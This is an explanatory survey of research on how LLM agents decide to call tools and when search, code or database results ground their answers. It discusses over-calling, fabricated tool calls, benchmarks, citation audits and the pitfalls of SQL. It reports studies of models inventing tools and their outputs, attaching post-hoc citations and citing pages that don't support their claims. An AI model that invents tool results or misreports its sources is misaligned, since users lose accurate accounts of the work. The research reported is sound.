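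Other studies partly fit this picture. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) found a similar direction that also affected six tools not used to find it. Choosing which tool to call seems to involve additional directions. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) computed one vector per tool and used these vectors to switch calls from one tool to another, but left controlling long runs as an open problem. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) found that the directions for tools were irregular, which is plausible because a model learns about a particular tool from its context and has no fixed concept of it in the weights.

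### Calling too often, too rarely, or without a tool

A model can get the decision wrong in three ways, which need different remedies:

- **Over-calling:** the Harwick agent searches the web to find out how many months are in a year, or calls a tool when it should ask the user for a missing detail.
- **Under-calling:** the agent states the number of loans without querying the database.
- **Calling an unavailable tool:** the agent tries to text a reader with `send_sms`, which is not among its tools. Researchers often count the use of a listed but irrelevant tool here as well.

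(A call that carries out a harmful request is a separate problem, because it may be exactly the call the task needs.)

Over-calling is common. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested six small open models on a set of requests that included some with missing details. The models called a tool in 92% to 99% of the cases that needed one, but correctly held back in only 2% to 42% of the others. One asked Spotify to play something without knowing the song or the device, much like the model that filled in "living room" for the thermometer. Shi and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the decisions:

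P(call) = σ(βm + β_0)

Here m is the strength of the internal signals for calling a tool minus the strength of those against, and σ converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming one half. If the decision depended only on the balance of signals, β_0 would be zero. It was positive in all six models, so they leaned towards calling even when the signals were equal. Correcting for this improved overall accuracy in four of the models, but not in the two from Google's Gemma family. In the one model checked for this, the lean was already present before it was trained to follow instructions and use tools.

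Large commercial models also call tools they don't need. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, gave models a Python tool and school maths questions that each model usually answered correctly without it. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.10 calls per question, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.44 and Gemini 3 averaged 0.86. Gemini's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 86.5% when it had the tool, while Claude's rose slightly. Some of the fall may come from how the questions were chosen, since a model tends to score a little lower on any retest of questions picked because it did well on them without tools.

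Outcome rewards probably make over-calling worse. If a correct answer earns R and a call costs c, a call is worth making when

P(correct with the call) − P(correct without it) > c / R

When c = 0, any improvement, however small, justifies a call. Zeng and colleagues found that a model's average number of calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 during training of this kind. When they penalised correct answers by 0.05 per call, the average on three maths tests fell from 5.1 to 1.7, and accuracy dropped by about one point.

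Telling a model to call tools less often can make it skip calls it needs. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* when they described tools as expensive. They then trained a simple classifier on the activations just before the model starts its reply, to predict whether the model would fail without a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time. The title's claim that models "already know" goes further than this evidence, which shows that a classifier can predict the need for a tool from the activations. The classifier may rely partly on surface clues, such as very long numbers.

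Under-calling, or using tools too little, gets less attention. Cheng and colleagues gave Python to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to reason at length, and it made practically no calls on hard maths problems. Its accuracy still fell from 66.0% to 58.0%, apparently because the tool instructions disrupted its reasoning. When Sun and colleagues required a large Llama model to reason before acting, it wrote that it would call a tool but never produced a valid call, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%.

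### The Reasoning Trap

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked whether training a model to reason makes it more likely to call tools it does not have. For each of 296 tools, they wrote two requests that required that tool. In the first test the model had no tools, and in the second it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response in both tests was to say that the necessary tool was missing. Another language model judged whether the reply invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

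Researchers used reinforcement learning on tool tasks to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Only one version had to write out its reasoning before each tool call.

| Model | Failures with no tool | Failures with an irrelevant tool | Reward on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

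Training on school maths alone, without tools, also raised both failure rates. The model's general ability to follow instructions hardly changed, so a decline in that ability doesn't fully explain the increases.

Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is the factor most closely associated with the increase. But the version with reasoning also learned the task far better, so perhaps any method that raised the reward to 0.45 would have had the same side effect. Their test of models with a thinking mode that users can switch on and off avoids this problem, since the weights stay the same, and the effect was smaller. With thinking on, the failures of Qwen3-8B rose from 36.2% to 56.8% with an irrelevant tool, but only from 4.1% to 5.4% with no tool, a difference of about four requests.

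Instructing the model not to use unlisted tools only lowered the 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and invented replies lowered it to 55.8%, but the reward on the training task fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

Later work gives the finding partial support. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) builds an argument on it without a new test. Cheng and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned only on runs with Python kept writing programs when it had no Python and made up their output. Mixing in examples without tools restored most of its accuracy, which suggests that the choice of training examples matters as well as the amount of reasoning. The reasoning models they had not fine-tuned rarely called an available tool, so training in reasoning does not make every model call tools readily. None of these papers repeats the original experiment on a large current model. Zeng and colleagues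 found that leading models called an irrelevant tool about 20% of the time, but did not test whether reasoning was the cause.

### Large closed models

Activation studies need access to a model's internal numbers. People outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google receive only text from those companies' models, so they can count GPT's unnecessary calls but can't look for a vector like μ that might explain them. The companies could run the same experiments themselves.

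Results from the open models may not apply to current agents. The seven that Gong and colleagues tested had between 4 and 24 billion parameters, and for the main one they turned thinking off so that the first token would show the decision. A current agent may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before a call, and it could decide at any point in that reasoning. The study also did not check whether the model chose the right tool or filled in the right arguments.

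Results differed even among the seven models. On requests with no action verb, subtracting the vector stopped at least 93% of calls in six models but only 35.5% in the seventh, IBM's Granite. In the long trajectories, adding the vector made one model call a tool at 92.0% of the points where it had replied with text, compared with 7.5% for another model.

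## When a web search supports an answer

An agent that calls a search tool can still answer from memory. It can also copy a false number from a bad page, or cite a good page for something that isn't there. Counting tool calls doesn't separate these cases from a well-supported answer, but four conditions do. In the library example, the search returned "48,250 residents on 1 July 2025". The agent's population figure is grounded in that result if all of these hold:

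1. The source is correct. Harwick really had 48,250 residents on that date.
2. The relevant part of the source reaches the context. A number on a page that the agent never opened doesn't count.
3. The answer depends on the source. If the snippet had given another number, the agent would have written another number.
4. The answer reports the source faithfully. "48,250 in July 2025" does, and "nearly 50,000 in 2026" doesn't.

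The third condition is the hardest to check, because it concerns a run that never took place. A researcher can create that run by editing the tool result. Let y be the answer, s the passage that supports it, and s′ the same passage with a different fact in it. The answer's dependence on the passage is then

D = P(y | H with s) − P(y | H with s′)

where H is the history before the final answer. Suppose the model writes 48,250 in 96% of runs with the real snippet, and still writes it in 94% of runs when the snippet gives 52,900. D is 0.02, so the snippet contributed almost nothing. If two pages give the same figure, the researcher has to edit both, since the model could reasonably trust the unedited one.

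### Answers from memory and answers from false pages

An agent asked for the capital of Australia may run a search, retrieve a page about Canberra and cite it. The page is correct, the relevant line is in the context, and the answer matches it. But the model would probably have written "Canberra" whatever the page contained, so the answer doesn't depend on the page and the third condition fails. A reader who follows the link finds nothing wrong. If a fact has changed since the knowledge cutoff, however, the model can give the old answer and link to a page that contains the new one.

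Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. The model already has its answer and attaches a citation to a passage that fits. They found it in up to 57% of citations. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the work with a control that the earlier method lacked, and found it in roughly one citation in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. (Both papers call such citations "unfaithful". In the terms used here they fail on dependence, even if they report the page accurately.)

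Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers. These agents post-rationalized about as often as the model they started from, and one did so slightly more often. This is unsurprising, since these rewards depend only on the final answer.

The reverse case is a faithful report of a false page. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, describes an experiment in which researchers posted about an invented concept on websites that AI search tools cite. Four tools cited it within a week, although most of the other topics the researchers tried had no such success. A tool that retrieves such a post and repeats it accurately meets every condition except the first. The answer is still false, and reading the same page more carefully would not help. The agent would need a second source, or some reason to doubt the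 first. (How models respond when researchers plant false search results is a separate question.)

### LiveBrowseComp

A model's score on a search test may depend heavily on what it learned in training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tries to measure how much. It starts with BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that are supposed to require long browsing. A typical question lists obscure clues about a school, such as a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003, and asks for the school's name.

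Six models first attempted BrowseComp and three other tests without any tools. They had four attempts at each question, which counted as solved if any attempt was right. The best score on BrowseComp was 44.5%, by MiniMax M2.5. Across all models and tests, scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%.

Taking the best of four attempts can overstate how well a model does on one. If MiniMax solved each of those questions only once in four tries, its single-attempt average would be about 11%. Humanity's Last Exam, one of the other tests, consists of difficult academic questions, so success without a search engine is unsurprising. A closed-book score also can't distinguish broad knowledge from having seen the test questions in training, but in either case the correct answers didn't come from a search.

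In the second experiment, the agents' search tool could not find documents that supported the answers. The researchers used a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, labeled to show which ones support each answer. They deleted the supporting documents and left the irrelevant ones, along with "hard negatives" that look relevant but don't support the answer. The table gives the share of questions solved in at least one of four attempts.

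| Model | No tools | Search without supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with a useless search tool than with no tool. The researchers argue that a robust agent would have kept a plausible answer when its searches found nothing, and that the hard negatives instead led these agents to abandon such answers.

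The same numbers can also be read more favorably, because an agent that abandons a correct hunch after many failed searches is letting the results affect its answer, as the third condition requires. For many users, "I could not confirm this" would be better than a lucky guess, but it counts as a failure in these scores, as do wrong answers and runs that hit a limit. The drop in scores therefore shows that failed searches lead to fewer correct answers, but not how often the agents asserted something false instead.

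In the third experiment, the researchers traced where the key information in each query first appeared in the agent's trajectory. For every model, more than half of the queries contained information that came from the model's own reasoning rather than a retrieved document, and the share passed 60% late in the runs. When a search returned a supporting document, the agents used it only 24.7% to 32.2% of the time. The researchers counted a document as used if its evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. This measure misses cases where an agent came back to a document later, so the true rate may be somewhat higher.

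The researchers then wrote 335 new questions that models could not answer from memory. Each depends on at least one fact from the previous 90 days, taken from databases of news, films, video games, sports, earthquakes and software flaws. They left out famous events. One question was to name a program that has a newly disclosed security flaw and a Canadian developer whose name includes a word for a nest-building bird. The answer is WorkTime. The researchers dropped any question that at least one of three testers could solve within 30 minutes.

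Without tools, all the models scored below 2%. With tools, the eleven models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2% on the new questions over four attempts, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. GPT-5.4 scored highest on the new questions, at 43.2%, down from 72.1% on BrowseComp. The paper reports a drop of roughly 25 to 40 points, but the drops in its results table range from 13.8 to 35.8 points, and nine of the eleven models lost more than 25.

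The new questions don't seem to be harder for people. A separate group of annotators, who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time.

### Is it wrong to search for a guess?

One possible objection is that checking a good guess is a sensible way to search. Someone who recognises two of five clues should look up the obvious candidate first and see whether it fits the other three. This is quicker than starting from nothing, and it can produce a fully grounded answer, provided the searcher would have dropped the candidate if the page had contradicted it. On this view, the figure for queries that start from the model's own ideas is not evidence of a fault.

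I think the objection is right about that figure. The method also works well on BrowseComp, where search raised MiniMax's score by 28.5 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 49.4. Even there, the agents did more than confirm answers they could already give.

The other results are harder to dismiss. A good guess-and-check searcher has to notice when a document supports a different answer, and these agents made no visible use of about 70% of the supporting documents they retrieved. Their scores also fell sharply on recent facts, where the model has no good guess to start from, although people found those questions no harder. So the agents seem to be better at confirming a candidate answer than at finding one, but they can still find some. Closed-book scores were below 2%, so nearly all of the 28% to 43% must have come from searching.

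Some of the drop may have other causes. The agents took more turns on the new questions and had a fixed context of 256,000 tokens with no summarization, so they could have run out of room more often during long searches. Answers to BrowseComp, the older test, may also be online, which would raise its scores.

BrowseComp rankings still predict performance on the new test to some extent, so the claim that they no longer do is too strong. The rank correlation between the two tests is 0.74, where 1 would mean an identical order, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. The same three models (Seed 2.0, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) lead both tests. Someone who used the BrowseComp ranking to choose a search agent in early 2026 would have chosen reasonably well, but would have expected far too high a success rate on recent events.

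### Audits of citations

Users of AI search products get an answer with links but rarely see the trajectory behind it. An auditor can check whether the linked pages support the answer, which mostly tests the fourth condition, faithful reporting. This check can't show whether the answer depended on those pages, and a supported answer can still be false if the pages are wrong.

*DeepTRACE* (2025), a method for auditing research agents, defines two measures. Let C_ij be 1 if statement i cites source j, and F_ij be 1 if source j really supports statement i, with both 0 otherwise. Then

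citation accuracy = Σ C_ij F_ij / Σ C_ij

citation thoroughness = Σ C_ij F_ij / Σ F_ij

If an answer has seven citations and four point to sources that support its claims, its citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. If its sources could have supported ten such citations, its thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%. An agent can improve its accuracy by citing sources only for the safest claims, but this lowers its thoroughness.

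The largest recent audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), studied the summaries that Google places above its search results. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) examined long research reports, and *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined answers to open questions in biomedicine.

| Audit | Sample | Method | Share lacking support |
|---|---|---|---|
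| Xu and colleagues | 98,020 claims in 7,491 summaries, March to April 2026 | A language model compares each claim with all the pages its summary cites | 11.0% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Reports by 11 commercial models, on questions from a pool of 130 | A language model compares each sentence with the page it cites | 23% to 61%, depending on the model |
| *OpenBioRQ* | 4,649 citations of existing papers by three open models | A language model compares each claim with the paper it cites | 15.9%, and another 46.7% have only partial support |

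Xu and colleagues checked their method most thoroughly. Two people relabelled 100 of the model's verdicts, and the label they agreed on matched the model's in 98 cases. Of all the claims, 7.0% did not appear in any cited page, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and 1.4% were supported by some cited pages and contradicted by others. In one contradiction, Google's summary described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, while a cited page said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

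The 11.0% figure is probably too high. The researchers did not collect the text of social media posts and videos, which the summaries often cite. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cite them, the share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also count against Google unfairly, because the cited pages had often changed by the time the researchers saved them.

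Claims from more credible sites were not reliably better supported. The sites that Google's summaries cited had an average credibility score of 0.73 out of 1, compared with 0.61 for all the ordinary results on the first page, but the top three ordinary results scored slightly higher than the cited sites.

The research reports did much worse. For the commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the share of citations whose page supported the facts ranged from 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who clicks a link and sees a relevant page could easily assume that the page supports the claim.

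Some of the method's rules lower these scores. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to every earlier uncited sentence in that passage, including any the agent didn't mean it to cover. The judge also counts uncertain cases as failures. Each model probably answered about 30 questions rather than the full 130, because every model's rate of producing a usable report is a multiple of one thirtieth.

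*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that an earlier audit found much higher citation accuracy, at 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from the same benchmark. The models and harnesses differed, but a gap this large suggests that the result depends heavily on how the auditor matches claims to citations, so comparisons within one audit are more trustworthy than any single percentage.

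Worryingly for research agents, Onweller and colleagues found that the share of supported citations fell as they raised the maximum number of tool calls from 2 to 150. For GPT-5.4, it fell from 78.6% at 2 calls to 45.9% at 10 and 16.7% at 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell less, from 80.0% to 57.9%. The links stayed relevant throughout. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, which fits the finding that models become less accurate as the context grows. But the reports may not be comparable, because an agent that reads more may also make more claims, and more specific ones.

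*OpenBioRQ* distinguishes made-up references from real ones that don't support the claim. Nearly all the papers cited by two of its three models existed, but the third, GLM-5.1, often invented identifiers, mainly for clinical trials. Of the cited papers that existed, 37.4% fully supported the claim. The first judge model rated 15.9% as outright mismatches, and a second rated 10.6% that way.

Audits of this kind often use a company's programming interface (API) rather than the product the public uses. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds*, reports a comparison in which the API and ChatGPT cited the same websites more often than the same pages. An audit through the API is therefore only a rough guide to the links ChatGPT users get.

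### Factual errors with and without browsing

A model with imperfect citations may still make fewer errors than a model with no search tool. The cleanest test is to give one model the same questions with browsing on and off.

In August 2025, OpenAI tested the models in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) with and without browsing. On FActScore, which checks the individual facts in long answers, GPT-5 with thinking had an error rate of 3.7% without browsing and 1.0% with it. On two other sets of questions, the rate fell from 1.1% to 0.7% and from 1.4% to 0.8% with browsing. These figures come from OpenAI's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

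These are easy questions about well-documented subjects. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) uses much harder ones about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation had three rounds, and outside programming the model had to cite a source for every factual claim. A language model judged the answers and read the cited sources in full, including PDFs. The table gives the share of claims that failed or, for programming, the share of whole responses.

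| Subject | GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | With search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search helped a lot on average, but GPT did slightly worse with it on law and Claude did slightly worse on programming.

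The percentages are not comparable with OpenAI's. Outside programming, a claim fails here if its reference doesn't exist or the cited work doesn't support it, even if the claim is true. A model without search has to recall both the fact and its source, so a high failure rate is partly due to not remembering references.

Fan and colleagues counted the two kinds of failure separately for the questions on research papers. With search, Claude's rate of bad references fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT's fell from 28.1% to 6.4%. Even with search, the cited work failed to support the claim far more often, 29.5% of the time for Claude and 51.6% for GPT. In one case, a model cited a real paper about a set of test questions and said they covered "time-sensitive knowledge", when the questions must have answers that do not change over time. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly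 as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the search results. In those cases the second condition fails because the relevant passage never reaches the model's context.

The judge's decisions about whether a source supported a claim matched those of human reviewers 87.9% of the time. The two reviewers agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

Another widely quoted comparison is less useful. It doesn't measure how much search improves a given answer, because the benchmark uses different tasks for memory and for search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 30.6% accuracy from memory and 73.2% with search, and Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4% and 83.8%.

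OpenAI has published error rates for everyday ChatGPT use only with browsing on. In *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of the claims by GPT-5 with thinking were incorrect, and 4.8% of its responses contained a major error. For the older o3 model, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. Both models could browse, so most of that improvement must come from something other than access to the web.

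Models have become more accurate since then, but OpenAI's recent reports do not separate the effect of browsing from other changes. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August update, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol makes roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of deliberately difficult prompts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a further substantial drop on conversations where users had flagged an earlier model's error.

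## When running code or querying a database supports an answer

An agent that runs a program gets that program's exact result. In the library example, Python divided 312,480 by 48,250 and printed 6.48. A model doing the division in text could have gotten any digit wrong.

But the result is exact only for the program as written. If the librarian's "loans" excluded renewals and the SQL query counted them, the division would still be exact and the answer would still be wrong. An answer from a web page needs a correct source. With executed code that condition splits in two: the data have to be correct, and the program has to compute what the user asked for. The computer checks neither. (All this assumes that nothing corrupts the output on its way to the model.)

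### Writing, running and revising

Agents usually run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty program can do little damage. Some sandboxes start afresh for every call. Others work like a Jupyter notebook, which data analysts use to run a program in pieces, so that each piece can use the variables that earlier pieces created. Cheng and colleagues, who trained Qwen3 models to use Python, include the sandbox in their description of a run. If M_t is everything in the sandbox's memory after step t, a code call does two things:

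(o_t, M_t) = run(a_t, M_{t−1})

Only the observation o_t goes into the history H_t. M_t stays in the sandbox, so a table of 600,000 loans takes up no context.

Suppose the Harwick librarian asks which month of 2025 was the busiest, and the agent has a file of loans.

| Step | Code the model writes | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `import pandas as pd`<br>`loans = pd.read_csv("loans.csv")`<br>`print(len(loans))` | "604912" |
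| 2 | `print(loans["loan_date"].dt.month.value_counts().idxmax())` | "AttributeError: Can only use .dt accessor with datetimelike values" |
| 3 | `loans["loan_date"] = pd.to_datetime(loans["loan_date"])`<br>`print(loans["loan_date"].dt.month.value_counts().idxmax())` | "7" |

Step 2 fails because the file stores its dates as text. The error message describes the problem, and the model fixes it in one line without reloading the file. The answer, July, may still be wrong because the file covers both 2024 and 2025, and the program adds the two Julys together. This raises no error, since counting by month across several years is a valid calculation. The only clue is in step 1, where the number of rows is nearly double the 312,480 loans of 2025.

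Cheng and colleagues report a case in which running code didn't catch an error. Qwen3-30B had to count arrangements, treating symmetrical ones as the same. Reasoning in text, it got 2420/32, or 75.625, which can't be right because a count must be a whole number. Near the end, it wrote a single program with the same wrong assumptions, and rounding down to a whole number hid the problem. It answered 75, but the correct answer is 88. A version trained to run code between reasoning steps and use each intermediate result got 88.

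Short programs seem to help with this. Cheng and colleagues trained two small models on runs by different teachers. One teacher wrote short snippets and reused its variables, while the other wrote long, self-contained programs. The model that learned from short snippets was more accurate. It made 29.3 calls per problem, compared with 1.2 for the other model, yet its runs were little more than half as long. The teachers were different models, so their coding style may not be the only cause.

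Models can also waste effort checking the wrong thing. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, found that DeepSeek-R1 often did long calculations in text before turning to Python, and then redid Python's arithmetic by hand. They inserted hints such as "We don't need to doubt the accuracy of python calculations" into its solutions to 30 problems. A 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on these solutions used about 30% fewer tokens with about the same accuracy. Li and colleagues discouraged only the rechecking of arithmetic and kept the steps in which the model checked its code's logic. This seems right, since running code doesn't catch mistakes in its logic.

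This kind of checking is also associated with better results. In *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) found that stronger models more often verified intermediate results in code and revised failed attempts. Training on examples of this behaviour improved two of the three models they tried.

### Whether tools make new solutions possible

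Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, argue that a tool does more than prevent slips: it puts solutions within a model's reach that the model could practically never produce in text. They offer a formal proof. It concerns a model's support, the set of texts y that the model can produce with non-zero probability for a prompt x:

supp(p) = {y : p(y | x) > 0}

The argument has five steps:

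1. Reinforcement learning can't add anything to the support. A run with probability zero never happens, so it never earns a reward. Lin and Xu take this theorem from *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025).
2. A text with a probability of one in a trillion is out of reach in practice. Lin and Xu therefore set a small threshold ε and define the empirical support as the texts with at least that probability.
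3. A model with a tool can produce everything it could produce without one, by never calling the tool.
4. For some problems, the tool returns something that the model could otherwise only guess. Lin and Xu use a random oracle, an imaginary box that gives every input its own random string of m bits and always returns the same string for the same input. If a correct solution y* contains this string, then p_text(y* | x) = p_tool(y* | x) · 2^(−m).
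5. If m is large enough, ε can lie between these two probabilities. Then y* is in the empirical support of the model with the tool and outside that of the model without it.

With m = 20, for example, a solution that appears in half the runs with the tool would appear in about one run in two million without it.

Several of these premises are idealised. Step 1 is true but almost uninformative about real models. A language model gives every token some probability, however small, so every finite text is already in its support, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge in a revised version of their paper. Once we add the threshold ε, step 1 is no longer a theorem, because training can raise a solution's probability from below ε to above it.

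In practice, reinforcement learning only occasionally enables a model to solve questions it could not solve before. Wu and colleagues gave models up to thousands of attempts at each question, before and after this training. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts the original model also solved every puzzle. In six comparisons, newly solved questions made up at most 2% of the trained models' successes, and the models lost the ability to solve more questions than they gained. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the original model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts.

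In much of current practice, reinforcement learning only reweights solutions the model could already produce, but there are exceptions. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes families of tasks that the original model never solved. The researchers first rewarded solutions by the share of tests they passed, and then rewarded only full success. For about 450 steps the model made almost no progress, and then it suddenly learned to solve nearly all the tasks.

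Step 3 holds when the threshold ε is zero, but it can also fail when ε is higher. A model with a tool assigns some probability to calling it, so a text solution whose probability was just above ε can fall below it. A tool can make a model perform worse even when the model hardly uses it, as Python did with the larger Qwen3 model that Cheng and colleagues tested.

Step 4 depends on the random oracle. A model could in principle work out much of what real code computes in text, so it wouldn't have to guess. Lin and Xu address this in a second theorem about length. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens as a program, while writing out the checks would take many millions. For any context limit, some problem is large enough that only the program fits. This assumes that the computer finishes in a reasonable time and that there is no shortcut in text, such as the short formula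 for adding up the numbers from 1 to ten million.

For a database, though, the guessing argument is almost literally true. A model can't work out the number of loans in Harwick by reasoning from its weights, so without the database it would have to guess six digits. Lin and Xu extend their argument to search engines and databases in an appendix and point out that the tool doesn't need to be deterministic.

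The proof shows that a correct solution becomes possible, but the model may still fail to write the right program. Lin and Xu separately tested how often models succeed, using 512 hard competition problems. After reinforcement learning with Python, Qwen3-8B solved 51.3% in one attempt, compared with 35.9% for a text-only model. With 256 attempts per problem, the figures were 82.0% and 68.4%. The text-only model appears to be the original Qwen3-8B, so the comparison mixes the effects of Python and extra training. But text-only reinforcement learning rarely widens the range of problems a model can solve in hundreds of attempts, so most of the gap at 256 attempts probably comes from Python.

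### Correct answers with missing reasoning

Using Python raised the score of Lin and Xu's model by about nine points even on the problems that depended least on computation. One reason may be that a model can use code to search for an answer it can't derive. One of their problems is to count the pairs (m, n), with both numbers up to 100, for which a certain polygon exists. The model derived an equation, wrote a program to test all 10,000 pairs and gave the printed total, 940, as its answer.

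The answer is correct, but for each pair the program only checked whether a function had opposite signs at the two ends of an interval. That check misses a function that crosses zero twice in between, and a complete solution would have to rule out such double crossings.

In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) use the term "tool-induced myopia" for this habit of narrowing reasoning to what the tool can compute. Using code for a calculation inside a full derivation doesn't count as myopia. They collected 1,679 competition problems for which a language model judged Python useful but not sufficient, and gave 1,000 of these to seven models, with and without Python. GPT-5 compared each model's two solutions to each problem, in random order, and picked the one with fewer reasoning errors.

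| Model | Correct without Python | Correct with Python | Comparisons won by the solution without Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 54.4% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 54.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 41.3% |
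| Average | 37.8% | 43.3% | 52.4% |

The paper's summary reports gains of up to 19.3 points in correct answers, while solutions without the tool win "up to 41.5% more often", but these numbers come from different models. The 19.3-point gain is from o4-mini, whose solutions with Python won slightly more than half of the pairwise comparisons. The 41.5% is the ratio between GPT-4.1-mini's win rates, 58.6% without Python and 41.4% with it. That model also got fewer answers right with Python. Claude Opus 4, which had the second-largest gain from Python, didn't lose the pairwise comparison either.

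Python looks worse on other measures. All seven models left out more of the reference solution's steps when they had Python (48.8% on average, against 46.2%), though this measure also penalises valid solutions that take a different route. A separate model that grades individual steps lowered Claude's score from 77.9% to 57.8%. Solutions with Python had fewer arithmetic errors but usually more logical errors and unsupported assumptions, as one would expect if models search for an answer instead of deriving it.

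Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also found that the reasoning got worse as the number of tool calls rose. They attribute this to reliance on the tool, but harder tasks probably need more calls and produce weaker solutions. They read the ten most suspicious solutions from each model and found the problem in 54.3% of them. Because they selected the most suspicious solutions, this figure doesn't estimate how common the problem is overall.

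Two remedies improved GPT-4.1's reasoning in the comparisons. Telling it to treat code results only as hints also lowered its accuracy from 27.0% to 25.1%. Training it on pairs of better and worse solutions improved the reasoning further and left accuracy slightly above the original 27.0%, at 27.6%.

How much this matters depends on what the user needs. Someone who asks for a proof needs the derivation, because checking the first million cases doesn't prove the rest. An engineer who plans to reuse a formula needs to know when it holds. But if a question has a finite number of cases and the program checks every one correctly, the search is a proof. If the answer is easy to verify, such as the root of an equation, it hardly matters how the model found it. To find the busiest month, the librarian needs only a program that counts the right rows.

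### From a question to a query

For a database, the program is usually an SQL query. Researchers use the term text-to-SQL for turning an ordinary question into such a query. The model starts from the database's schema. It has to match the words of the question to columns, choose which rows to keep, join tables if the data are spread over several, and decide what to count or add up. An agent can also run small queries first, for instance to check whether a column stores "Yes" or "Y".

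Suppose a shop's `orders` table for this week has five rows:

| order_id | customer |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ana |
| 2 | Ben |
| 3 | Ana |
| 4 | Cleo |
| 5 | Ana |

The manager asks how many customers ordered this week. The query `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders` counts rows and returns 5. The query `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer) FROM orders` counts different names and returns 3, which is the right answer. Neither raises an error. Using `COUNT(customer)` looks as if it would count customers, but it also returns 5 because it counts every row in which the column isn't empty.

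An agent that ran the wrong query and replied "5 customers" would be accurately reporting what the query returned. Anyone who looked at the table would notice the mistake if it had five rows, but if it had five million, the agent would probably see only the total.

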